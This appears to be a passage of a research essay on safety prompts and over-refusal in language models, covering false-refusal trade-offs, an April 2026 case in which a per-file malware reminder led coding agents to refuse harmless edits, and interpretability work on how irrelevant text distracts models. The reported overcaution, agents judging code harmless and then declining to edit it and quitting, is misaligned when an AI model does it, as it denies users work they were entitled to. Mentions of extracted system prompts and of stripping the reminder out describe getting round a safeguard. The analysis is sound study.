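| Safe requests refused, out of 999,000 | 45,900 | 58,400 | 12,500 |

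The stricter prompt causes about 250 extra false refusals for each extra unsafe request it stops, whereas the vague prompt averages about 61 false refusals for each correct one. The measured difference in d′ between the two prompts was not significant, so d′ may well be 2.36 for both. In that case, the figure of 250 rises to about 360.

Real services should do much better than this, because benchmark designers choose safe requests that look unsafe. Meta's paper on Llama 2, as quoted in *llama we doing this again*, reported a false refusal rate of about 0.05% on the company's own helpfulness test data. With its default prompt, however, the model fully refused 38% of XSTest's safe requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found consistently more over-refusal on XSTest than on 1,000 safe queries from real users. If one in a hundred safe requests resembled those in XSTest and the model never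 refused the others, the stricter prompt would cause about 2.5 extra false refusals for each extra unsafe request stopped.

A developer needs to know what users ask. Tools for hospitals, security companies and crime novelists receive many harmless requests that mention poison, break-ins or murder, so the same safety prompt will cause far more false refusals in them than in a tool that formats spreadsheets.

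Even 250 false refusals could be acceptable if the unsafe answer they prevent would help someone build a weapon, but they would be hard to justify if that answer is already on the first page of a web search. Röttger and colleagues think some over-refusal is reasonable if a model becomes significantly safer, since a false refusal does not obviously cause harm itself. That is true of most of their examples, but a refusal to explain the signs of an overdose could lead to a death. Unlike a single threshold for all topics, separate rules for weapons and medicine can reflect these differences.

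### Attempts to improve discrimination

An ideal safety prompt would make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it refuse more harmless ones. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), an ordinary safety instruction cut a model's harmful answers on XSTest to 1.11%, but the model refused 44.09% of the safe requests. The researchers then used automatic optimisation to look for a better instruction, in some cases replacing words with lists of numbers that the model reads directly. None of the 21 candidates from two such methods reduced both harmful answers and refusals of safe requests, and these methods increased over-refusal by 5.6 to 14.5 percentage points.

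*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that safety prompts also led models that work with images to refuse more harmless questions about pictures, up to 43.7% for Qwen3-VL on one set. The prompts caused little extra over-refusal when the models had to locate something in a picture instead of answering a question about it.

The strongest sign that safety prompts help models tell harmful requests from harmless ones comes from requests whose danger is hard to notice. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long text and asked the model to put them together. On one task with 64,000 tokens of text, a safety prompt with an instruction to consider whether the result would be harmful raised GPT-4.1's share of safe responses from 13% to 67%.

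If the prompt had achieved a gain of this size only by lowering the threshold, it would have raised a false-alarm rate of 2%, for example, to about 31%. The researchers also tested the prompt on 100 harmless but sensitive queries, and its effect on over-refusal varied between models. Where over-refusal rose only slightly, the prompt must have improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A plausible reason is that it told the model to make a check it would otherwise have skipped.

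xAI reports a similar benefit for ordinary requests. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the model reasoned explicitly about a refusal policy in its system prompt, refused far more harmful requests and became "more precise" by refusing only those with clear criminal intent. For Grok Code Fast 1, xAI says that the prompt and safety training together improved refusals "without affecting benign queries". Neither document gives a refusal rate for harmless requests, so nobody outside the company can calculate d′ from them.

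Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment gave models little chance to benefit in this way. They set the frontier models to low reasoning effort and turned off Qwen 3.6's thinking mode. They also limited the open-weight models to 512 tokens of output, which may have cut short the two DeepSeek models that reason at length before answering. Those two had the lowest d′ of the 13 models, at 0.98 and 1.18.

The prompts also differed in content. Most of the 72 prompts set priorities for the model but included little about what separates safe from unsafe. xAI's policy lists the crimes it covers and uses clear intent as the test for refusal, which gives the model a distinction to apply. Researchers would have to vary the reasoning and the level of policy detail separately, and report refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, to find out which makes the difference.

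## A malware reminder attached to every file

Anthropic's coding software repeated a safety instruction after every file the model opened, whereas most refusal experiments give the instruction once, before the request. In April 2026, users reported that agents checked the users' code, correctly judged it harmless and then declined to edit it.

### Two readings of one sentence

When Claude Code's model requests a file, the software adds the file's contents to the conversation. The software also added a reminder after the contents, instructing the model to consider whether the file was malware, and to "refuse to improve or augment the code".

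The ban was evidently meant for malicious code, but the sentence containing it didn't state that condition. If "the code" means malware, the model must check the file and not improve it if it is malicious. But "the code" could also mean the file just opened, in which case the model must check the file and must not edit it, whatever the check finds.

The second reading fits a developer's post in Hacker News' *Regression*. The developer used Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, to write code for a company project. According to the post, the agent spent time and tokens confirming that each file was not malware, then concluded that it was "disallowed to augment or write any code" and quit. The company still had to pay for these sessions.

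This failure seems to have a different cause from the false refusals on XSTest, although a count of refusals would treat them alike. On XSTest, alarming words apparently led the models to mistake harmless requests for harmful ones. Here the agent had classified the code correctly, so being better at recognising malware would not have helped.

### What happened in April 2026

Claude Code added support for Opus 4.7 in version 2.1.111 on 16 April, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), a Japanese summary of the releases, dates version 2.1.117 to 22 April. Anthropic's notes for that version list a fix for subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task. Subagents running on a different model from the main agent had been "incorrectly flagging file reads with a malware warning".

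The note doesn't explain the fault, but it mentions different models, which suggests that Claude Code attached the warning only for some models and sometimes checked the wrong agent's model. Fixing that mistake would keep the warning from subagents that should not receive it, but would not change how a model that did receive it interpreted it.

The Managed Agents complaint appeared later in April. Its title called the problem a regression, meaning the return of a fault that developers had already fixed, and said the reminder was "still" causing subagents to refuse. The release note covers Claude Code, so the fix may never have reached the hosted Managed Agents service. Some commenters suggested working around the reminder by removing it from the program or writing a replacement for Anthropic's software, but the developer pointed out that Managed Agents customers could not simply supply their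 own software.

Bolt, a service that builds applications with AI, described a similar problem in an undated incident notice. Opus 4.7 occasionally commented on whether ordinary code was "malicious" or "benign", and sometimes paused or failed to finish a task. Bolt called this a formatting issue in the model's output and advised customers to switch to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet until it had a fix. The notice does not mention a reminder, so it is better evidence of the symptom than of any particular cause.

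By June, Anthropic seems to have dropped the reminder from Claude Code. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) lists the instructions that Piebald, a maker of developer tools, extracted from version 2.1.186, released on 22 June. None of the file-reading reminders listed is about malware. The list covers only the program that users install, so it would not include any text that Anthropic's servers might add.

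Claude Code sends the remaining reminders when a file is empty, when it has cut a file short or when a PDF is too large to read at once. Software can check each of these conditions. The malware warning was unusual because software can't easily determine whether a program is malicious, so Anthropic attached the warning to harmless files too and left the judgement to the model.

### What the user reports can establish

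These reports show that the failure happened, but not how often. People whose agents edited files normally had little reason to post about it, and nobody counted the sessions in which the reminder had no visible effect.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from the reminder and how much from the model. In another Hacker News thread, a commenter suggested that the change could be in Opus 4.7 itself, which seemed to be a new base model. Bolt's advice to switch models fits that explanation. But the same commenter thought that Claude Code's prompt might contain more language about refusing malware than the prompt for ordinary chats. Both could matter, since a model that follows instructions more literally would be more likely to apply a badly worded ban to every file. Running Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the same harmless files, with and without the reminder, would separate the two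 effects.

Other faults affected Claude Code that spring. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced complaints about worse answers to three changes:

- Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed this on 7 April.
- A bug introduced on 26 March repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
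- On 16 April, Anthropic added limits on the length of the model's messages to the system prompt. It removed them on 20 April.

The malware reminder is not one of the three changes, so complaints that Claude had become forgetful or careless that spring are poor evidence against it. An agent that declares a file harmless and then refuses to edit it is much better evidence, because none of the three changes would obviously cause that.

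Unlike the malware reminder, the length limits have a measured effect. The instruction told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the system prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. The instruction had nothing to do with safety, but it shows that a company can test a short addition to a prompt for weeks and still miss a loss in coding quality.

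Anthropic promised to test every later change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, and to apply model-specific changes only to the models they were written for. Those measures address the risk that a new model will interpret old wording differently. They would protect users from a similar reminder only if Anthropic also applied them to text that the software inserts after a file, which is not strictly part of the system prompt.

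### Why repetition matters

The reminder stayed in the conversation after the model had dealt with the file. As Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains, Claude Code appends each file to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again on the next turn. If an agent reads one file per turn and each file carries a reminder, the number of copies the model has processed after n files is

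$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

For 20 files, that is 210 copies. Of these, 190 are repeats, which together cost about as much as 19 new copies because Anthropic stores text it has already processed and charges a tenth of the normal input price to reuse it. The model's own analysis probably costs more, since the model has to generate it for each file, and any analysis that stays in the conversation adds to the input on later turns.

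One commenter proposed running the malware check and then, if the file was harmless, restoring the conversation to its state before the check. The agent would still have to analyse each file, but its context would not keep dozens of malware verdicts during the rest of its work.

Repetition also gives a model more chances to misread the instruction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it did so after one file in every hundred, and that each reading was independent of the others. The chance of at least one misreading in a session with 50 files would be

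$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

In practice, the readings are not independent, because each answer becomes part of the text the model continues from. One Hacker News user told Claude that the code wasn't malware, and Claude agreed and stopped scanning those files. An early refusal could make later ones more likely. This matters most for agents that work unattended. A user who is present can correct a misunderstanding in one sentence, but the agent in the Managed Agents report was unattended and ended its session.

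### The case for a reminder

A request to improve malware can look ordinary. A user might write "Fix the connection error in client.py" when the file sends stolen passwords to a server. The model can discover this only by reading the file, which may happen long after it has read the system prompt. If a reminder follows the file's contents, the model sees it after reading the code and before editing it.

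The long-text experiment supports this argument, since GPT-4.1 handled harmful requests scattered in pieces much better when told to consider the result. Malware split across several files poses a similar problem, since each file may look innocent by itself. A check after every file might miss it, because the model also has to consider what the files do together.

Claude Code already had other protection against malicious use. *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025), a copy captured on 9 December 2025, includes a rule to refuse requests for destructive techniques, attacks on supply chains and "detection evasion for malicious purposes". Piebald's *claude code system prompts* (2026) shows that a separate rule on malicious activities was still present on 17 April, the day after Opus 4.7 was released. The benefit of the file reminder is therefore only what it added to that rule, which may be much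 less than its benefit would be without any other protection.

To measure what the reminder contributes, researchers would need to run the same coding tasks with neither instruction, with each one alone and with both. Comparing only the first and last conditions would not show whether the reminder contributed anything. Researchers would also need to count completed harmless edits as well as refused malicious requests, because counting only explicit refusals of harmless requests could miss an agent that delivers a correct malware analysis and stops without making the edit.

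Some of the harmless tasks should involve security work. The December prompt explicitly allowed authorised security testing and defensive security. A developer of antivirus software may need to edit a file of malware samples, and a tester may need a small exploit to confirm that a repair works. The reminder is relevant to both files, but an unconditional ban would block work that the system prompt permits. One Hacker News user complained more generally that people criticise AI-written code as insecure, but the model's guardrails obstruct attempts to secure it.

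Another commenter compared the reminder to an insurance policy that protects Anthropic at its users' expense. The comparison accounts for the burden on users but omits the people whom the malware would have harmed. They would benefit far more than Anthropic if the reminder stopped even a few serious attacks that the system prompt missed. If it stopped none, the checks and abandoned sessions burdened users without making anyone safer.

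### Comparison with the long-conversation reminder

Anthropic also inserts a reminder into long chats with Claude to help the model keep following its instructions. This reminder can also recur, but it depends on the conversation, not on how many files an agent opens. A coding task that required reading 50 files would have triggered the malware reminder 50 times, even if the user's request was short.

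The two reminders also appear in different places. Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message, while the malware reminder followed a file that might contain text written by an attacker, which is a difficult position for a genuine instruction. Some models may apply an instruction in this position too broadly, as happened in April, and others may ignore it. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message placed directly after a tool result.

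The biggest difference is that a model can take the instruction about the long-conversation reminder literally and still carry on with an unrelated task. The Opus 5 system prompt tells Claude to follow that reminder if it is relevant and otherwise to continue normally. The model may still misjudge what is relevant. But in the Managed Agents report, the agent had already judged the code correctly, so a ban that explicitly depended on that judgement would have left it free to make the edit.

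## How irrelevant text interferes inside the model

Bad wording can explain the refusals that followed the malware reminder, but not why a general security instruction made o3 worse at ordinary programming problems. Researchers have mostly used arithmetic and simple factual questions to study how irrelevant text does harm, because each question has a single right answer that they can trace through the model's calculation.

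### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

For *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems, in many variations. In one problem, Maria uses an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the model has to work out the cost of a year's supply, which is $48. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With that sentence included, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. With a different prompt, which included an instruction to split the problem into parts, the model attributed the neighbour's ten months to Maria and answered $960.

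Working step by step, the model solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Adding the instruction "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy on the altered problems to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%. The model solved every altered version of only 6 of the 100 problems, or 15 with the instruction to ignore irrelevant information.

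Accuracy was lower when the added sentence fitted the problem's topic (63.1%) than when it did not (80.7%). But Shi and colleagues had selected problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, so any change of wording might have lowered the score somewhat. They had no neutral sentence for comparison.

Qu and Gomes (2026) included that control in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They added either a plausible but irrelevant clause or neutral text of the same length, with or without the clause's numbers.

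| Text added to the problem | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral text without numbers | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral text with the clause's numbers | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Plausible irrelevant clause | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Extra length alone did almost no harm. Most of the loss came from text that looked as though it belonged in the calculation.

Both of these models date from 2024, and the strongest models have since become much harder to distract. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues altered competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, three of which mixed in text from a second problem by alternating lines, words or single characters. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely resilient. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts, and open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average across the alterations.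 *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bangla arithmetic problems containing irrelevant details. Reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as standard models.

### Attention and dilution

Language models combine information from different parts of their input through *attention heads*. At each position in the text, a head gives a score to that position and every earlier one. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, using a formula called softmax:

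$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here s is a token's score and w its weight. The head collects information from each token in proportion to its weight.

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Germany is", and one attention head gives "Germany" a score of 3 and the other four tokens a score of 0. Since e³ is about 20.1, the weight on "Germany" is 20.1 / (20.1 + 4), or 83%. If the prompt instead starts with "Computers are useful." and each of that sentence's four tokens, including the full stop, scores 1, they add 4 × 2.72 = 10.9 to the denominator, and the weight on "Germany" falls to 57%. A checklist of 1,000 tokens that each score 0 would reduce it to 2%.

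This effect is called *attention dilution*. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies it as the cause of failures to find the right document among a million tokens. One remedy the paper studies is to multiply every attention score by a constant times the logarithm of the number of tokens, so the gap between the best match and everything else grows with the input's length.

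Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt and scored only the answer to the last. Accuracy fell in every open-weight model they tested, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters. They attribute the drop to dilution by the model's own earlier reasoning, which can run to many thousands of tokens, far more than the sentence about Maria's neighbour.

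Many heads also have spare attention and place much of their weight on the first token of the input, whatever it is. This pattern is called an *attention sink*. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that a small model trained to predict every token put 31.6% of its attention on the first token. The same model trained only to answer the final question put 4.9% there and retrieved information about equally well. If the existing tokens' scores stay the same, adding tokens shrinks all their weights by the same factor, so a first token that holds most of the weight also accounts for most of the loss. Added text can therefore receive a good deal of attention while reducing attention to the question only a little.

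### Contextual entrainment

Irrelevant text can also affect the answer by making its own words more likely. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a short context before an unfinished factual statement. They measured how this changed each candidate word's *logit*, the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities.

Niu and colleagues found that words from the context became more likely in all five models they tested, whether the context was related to the question, unrelated, or just a single random word such as "Promotion". They call this effect *contextual entrainment*, and it was stronger for false statements than for true ones. The words usually started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the context could make them 10 to 100 times more likely. If the other logits hardly change, this corresponds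 to a logit increase of 2.3 to 4.6. A word that starts at 1 in 100,000 and becomes 100 times more likely still has a probability of only 1 in 1,000.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers attached an on/off switch to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the correct answer and the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, the method picked out 36 heads.

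| With a distracting context | All heads on | 36 heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct capital | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting word | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Average rank of the distracting word | 37.5 | 1,289.6 |

With no context, the distracting word had an average rank of about 1,757, so switching off the heads removed most of the effect. Switching them off did little damage to other abilities, such as translation and spelling correction. The correct capital had an average rank of 1 throughout, so in this test entrainment moved the wrong word closer to the top without putting it first.

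Other types of fact gave different sets of 30 to 110 heads. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) studied six models and found heads in each that recurred across at least half of the 16 types of fact. Turning off these shared heads, 2% to 4% of the total, roughly halved the tendency to repeat whole sentences from the context.

Larger models are not necessarily less prone to entrainment. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As the models grew, the boost to a word from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, but the boost to a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at rejecting false claims and at copying patterns, and a random word contains no claim to reject. These are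 old models without chat training, so the trend may not continue in current ones.

### How the correct answer loses support

Entrainment explains why a distracting word's logit rises, but not why the correct answer's logit often falls. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) investigates this drop in five *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Its running example is "The capital of Germany is", preceded by different texts.

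| Text in front | Kind of context | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | States the answer | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Related | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | Random word | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | Irrelevant | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Irrelevant, more content words | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | False | −2.6 |

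The related sentence helps here, presumably because it shows what kind of answer the question needs. In Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, however, a sentence on the same topic did more harm than an unrelated one, probably because it contained a number that seemed usable.

If the logit of "Berlin" falls by 1.1 and another word's logit stays the same, the odds of "Berlin" against that word fall to about a third of what they were. But the other word's logit may fall too, and only differences between logits affect probabilities. Averaged over many facts in Llama 3.1 8B, short irrelevant statements lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45 but its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28. Irrelevant paragraphs of about 100 tokens lowered the logit by 1.88 and the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5 7B, the short statements raised the correct answer's logit by 0.52.

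Kukreja and colleagues followed the irrelevant text through the model in four steps:

1. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, add associated information to "Germany". The sentence about computers leaves this almost unchanged, so the model has not lost what it knows about Germany. The same layers add associations to "Computers".
2. *Parroting heads* copy words such as "Computers" to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. They do so even if nothing in the question matches the earlier sentence.
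3. Some heads in the middle layers look for text that could answer the question. They mostly skip the irrelevant text, giving about 1% of their attention to unrelated filler, compared with 19% to 27% for an answer stated in the context.
4. The combined output of the middle-layer heads at the last position changes anyway, and the correct answer loses support.

### Why dilution is not the whole explanation

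To test the fourth step, the researchers ran each model on the question alone and saved the output of every attention head in the middle third of its layers at the last position. They then inserted these outputs into the run with irrelevant text. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models, but Qwen2.5 showed no clear recovery for long irrelevant text. In the same four models, the replacement also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a sentence that stated the answer, so it does not selectively undo the effect of irrelevant text.

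In another test, they left the outputs alone and blocked the same heads' attention from the last position to the irrelevant text. This raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17, although the irrelevant text had lowered it by an average of up to 1.88.

If these heads had failed because the irrelevant text took some of their attention, blocking their attention to it should have repaired much of the damage. Softmax redistributes the blocked tokens' weight to the remaining ones, so in the numerical example the weight on "Germany" would rise from 57% back to 83%. Blocking did not help, probably because the irrelevant text comes before the question. It has already altered what the model stores at "capital" and "Germany" in earlier layers, and the last position still reads those altered representations.

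The test covered only one position and a third of the layers, so dilution elsewhere could still contribute. But the effect of length is also evidence against dilution as the main cause. When Kukreja and colleagues varied the irrelevant text from 1 to 300 tokens, the loss stopped growing at about 50, whereas dilution would normally keep increasing. Similarly, Qu and Gomes found that neutral text as long as the harmful clause did almost no damage.

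### Intrusion heads

Since replacing a whole block of outputs also removed useful information, Kukreja and colleagues looked for individual heads to target. They gave each head h an *intrusion score*:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \,\max\left(0,\; D_i^{\text{question alone}} - D_i^{\text{with irrelevant text}}\right)$$

For each of N test prompts, a is the share of the head's attention from the last position that goes to the irrelevant text, and D is the head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the irrelevant text, and its contribution drops from 0.8 to 0.3. Its score for that prompt is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.15. A head whose contribution rises scores zero. The heads with the highest scores are called *intrusion heads*. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of the top 20 are in the last third of the layers.

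The information these heads carried from the irrelevant text supported words like "Computers" but barely opposed "Berlin". The correct answer lost support mainly because the heads contributed less from the question and from the last position. In Llama, the irrelevant text gained 9 percentage points of the heads' attention, of which about 8 had previously gone to the first token. In Qwen2.5 and GPT-2 XL, it gained 23 and 25 points, of which about 9 had previously gone to the words that state what the question asks for, so dilution may matter more in those models.

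None of Llama's top 20 intrusion heads is among Niu and colleagues' 36 entrainment heads, so the two methods found different heads. The lack of overlap is unremarkable, since two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one head on average.

Kukreja and colleagues then chose about ten intrusion heads per model, leaving out those that also retrieve useful information, and stopped them from reading the context from the last position. If P is what a head takes from the context, U is what it takes from everything else and a is the context's share of attention, this *mask* changes the head's output from P + U to

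$$\frac{U}{1-a}.$$

When a = 0.3, the mask removes the context's contribution and increases the rest by 43%. It therefore removes distracting content and reverses dilution within these few heads.

The researchers chose the heads using simple facts, then tested the mask on four other tasks, two on arithmetic and two on answering questions from documents. On average, the mask recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. On the arithmetic problems from Shi and colleagues' benchmark, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64% without distractors, 47% with them and 59% with the mask. Masking the top 20 heads, including some that retrieve useful information, recovered 30.5% of the lost accuracy.

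An *oracle* replacement recovered 97.6%. It swapped the model's entire internal state at the last position in one late layer for the state from the same question without the irrelevant text. This shows where the damage ends up, but it isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who has the clean prompt can use that prompt instead.

Using the mask doesn't require a clean prompt, but someone must specify which part of the input to block. When irrelevant text and a useful sentence appeared together, blocking both made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models. The average recovery is also uncertain. For questions about medical abstracts, it was 63% in the main results but 45% across only the conditions in which the researchers had tested all three interventions.

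### From facts to safety guidance

None of these experiments used safety guidance. The studies of entrainment and intrusion heads mainly used short factual prompts. *The Intrusion Pathway* relies almost entirely on base models, whereas such guidance usually goes to models trained to follow instructions. Applying the results to an irrelevant security checklist is therefore an inference.

Kukreja and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on identical prompts, without the usual chat format. The two versions share 13 of their top 20 intrusion heads. Replacing the internal state worked about as well in the tuned version, with recoveries of 95% to 100%. But on factual prompts, masking ten heads changed the correct answer's logit by less than 0.02 in either version, so the mask's success on the four tasks may not carry over to other kinds of prompt.

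Liu and Chu found that instruction tuning makes models much less vulnerable to this kind of distraction. They put a true sentence about something else, such as "Paris is part of France", in front of a question about Tokyo. Accuracy fell by an average of 32 points for three base models and by 4 for their instruction-tuned versions. A false statement about Tokyo itself still lowered the tuned models' accuracy by 17 points. Results from base models therefore probably exaggerate how much an irrelevant but true sentence affects a chat model.

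Qu and Gomes studied a setting closer to ordinary use, in which an instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model received problems in the normal chat format and reasoned step by step. They took problems that the model solved with neutral text but not with the irrelevant clause, and copied its internal representation of the question from the successful run into the failed one. Copying at layers up to 22 of 80 fully restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 it restored only 10%. Qu and Gomes conclude that the model chooses its arithmetic operations between those layers and that the irrelevant clause corrupts this choice.

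Within those layers, they found 134 heads that attend to the clause and make the model less likely to use it. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the failed problems, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads from other layers, so roughly a third of the failures responded to doubling these heads in particular. The test included only failed problems, so it does not show whether doubling the heads' output would spoil correct answers.

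The unrequested login and session packages in Andročec's applications resemble a corrupted plan more than a promoted word, because the code may be sound but carries out a step the task never needed. Entrainment could also contribute, since a checklist that mentions bcrypt should make that name more likely when the model chooses a library. But a checklist is also an instruction, unlike "Computers are useful", and the model could add the packages simply because it is following that instruction. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test a coding model with a security rule, a plain description containing the same technical terms, and neutral text of equal length. If the description led to as many unneeded libraries as the rule, the words themselves would be the likely cause.

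## Why instructions pull harder than other irrelevant text

The sentence about Maria's neighbour only gave information, whereas a security checklist gives instructions. There are four possible explanations for the extra effect of instructions. A model may treat any instruction in its input as relevant to the task. Safety wording may make it more likely to refuse. Several instructions may compete with each other and with the task. A rule that names something forbidden may make that thing more likely to appear. More than one of these explanations can be true, and most of the evidence comes from experiments that didn't test security guidance.

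### Presumed relevance

People normally assume that what someone tells them is relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice included relevance among the maxims of cooperative conversation. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later proposed that every utterance carries a presumption that it is worth the listener's effort, a principle quoted in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025). On their theory, according to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), a listener accepts the first interpretation that meets this expectation, even if the speaker never intended it. A programmer asked for a greeting page and given a rule about storing passwords might reasonably conclude that the page should have user accounts.

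If models make the same presumption, they should follow even instructions that they would recognise as unsuitable if asked. Reminding them that some instructions may not apply should also help them ignore the unsuitable ones. Researchers have tested both predictions with stored user preferences, which chat services add to the prompt regardless of what the user asks.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on writing formal messages for users whose stored preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each recipient. One application to a bank loan officer began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" The researchers retested four of the models with an added instruction to apply only the preferences that suited the task.

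| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied, without → with the instruction | Suitable preferences applied, without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% → 13% | 89% → 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% → 41% | 88% → 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% → 14% | 88% → 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% → 22% | 87% → 87% |

Without the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. Adding the instruction removed most of these errors, so the model could evidently tell the two apart. Because only the prompt changed, this is causal evidence that the models apply preferences by default. Yoon and colleagues also compared versions with and without reasoning in two model families, and in both, reasoning increased the use of suitable and unsuitable preferences.

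Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, investigated where the error arises. When they asked Gemma 4 31B only which preferences to apply, it correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones in BenchPreS. When it wrote the messages, its leakage score for those preferences was 9.44 out of 10. The researchers then had models label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress" and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two labels:

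$$s = \log p(\text{Apply}) - \log p(\text{Suppress})$$

One experiment compared prompts for labels alone, labels followed by a fixed phrase, and labels followed by a personalised answer. The score was read before the model had written any of the phrase or answer. For Ministral 3 14B on BenchPreS, requesting an answer raised the average score by 2.44, which multiplies the odds of "Apply" by about 11. Requesting a fixed phrase raised it by only 0.19, or a factor of 1.2 in the odds. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models still ranked suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before, so the change resembles the criterion shifts that safety prompts cause.

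Subtracting the estimated shift from the score made Ministral 3 8B reject 71% of unsuitable preferences, up from 15%. This is causal evidence that the shift produces the wrong decisions. The finished text improved less in some cases. On another dataset, the same model's leakage score fell only from 5.37 to 4.94.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) offers contextual entrainment as a rival explanation. A stored preference for lively gatherings made words such as "reunion" much more likely in an answer about a moody cat. But entrainment cannot easily explain the shift that Jang and colleagues measured, because all three of their prompts contained the same preferences.

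However, their results may not fully carry over to security guidance, because a request for a personalised answer itself suggests that preferences matter, whereas a request to sort a list gives the model no such reason to consider password rules. Jang and colleagues expect a similar shift wherever a model has to judge and answer in one prompt, but they tested only preferences.

The presumption may come from training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout part of a model's training text. The prompt "Think duck duck goose" then raised the model's accuracy on mathematics problems to 17%, compared with 6% for a model trained on the unedited text. "Think step by step" gave 15% after the edit. This is causal evidence that a phrase can gain its effect as an instruction from the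 text that surrounds it in training. If the instructions in training data nearly always apply, a model gets little practice at ignoring one that doesn't. Researchers could test that directly by training one model on data where many instructions are irrelevant and the correct answers ignore them, and comparing it with a model trained on ordinary data.

Models can handle a rule that includes a condition. *Test, then Route* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 4B follows rules of the form "if this is true, give one answer, otherwise another". The model evaluates the condition first and selects the action a few layers later. In one version of the experiment, replacing the model's internal state with one from a case where the condition had the opposite result changed the answer 99% of the time. A rule such as "Hash passwords with bcrypt" has no condition to evaluate, so the model would have to supply one.

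### A shift towards refusal

The second explanation applies only to guidance about harm. If it is right, safety wording will make a model more likely to refuse whatever the user asks, even if the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, looked for this movement inside eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters:

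1. They generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions around shared verbs, such as how to dispose of evidence and how to dispose of recyclable materials.
2. They gave each model the questions without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. Each time, they recorded the list of numbers that the final layer produced at the last input token.
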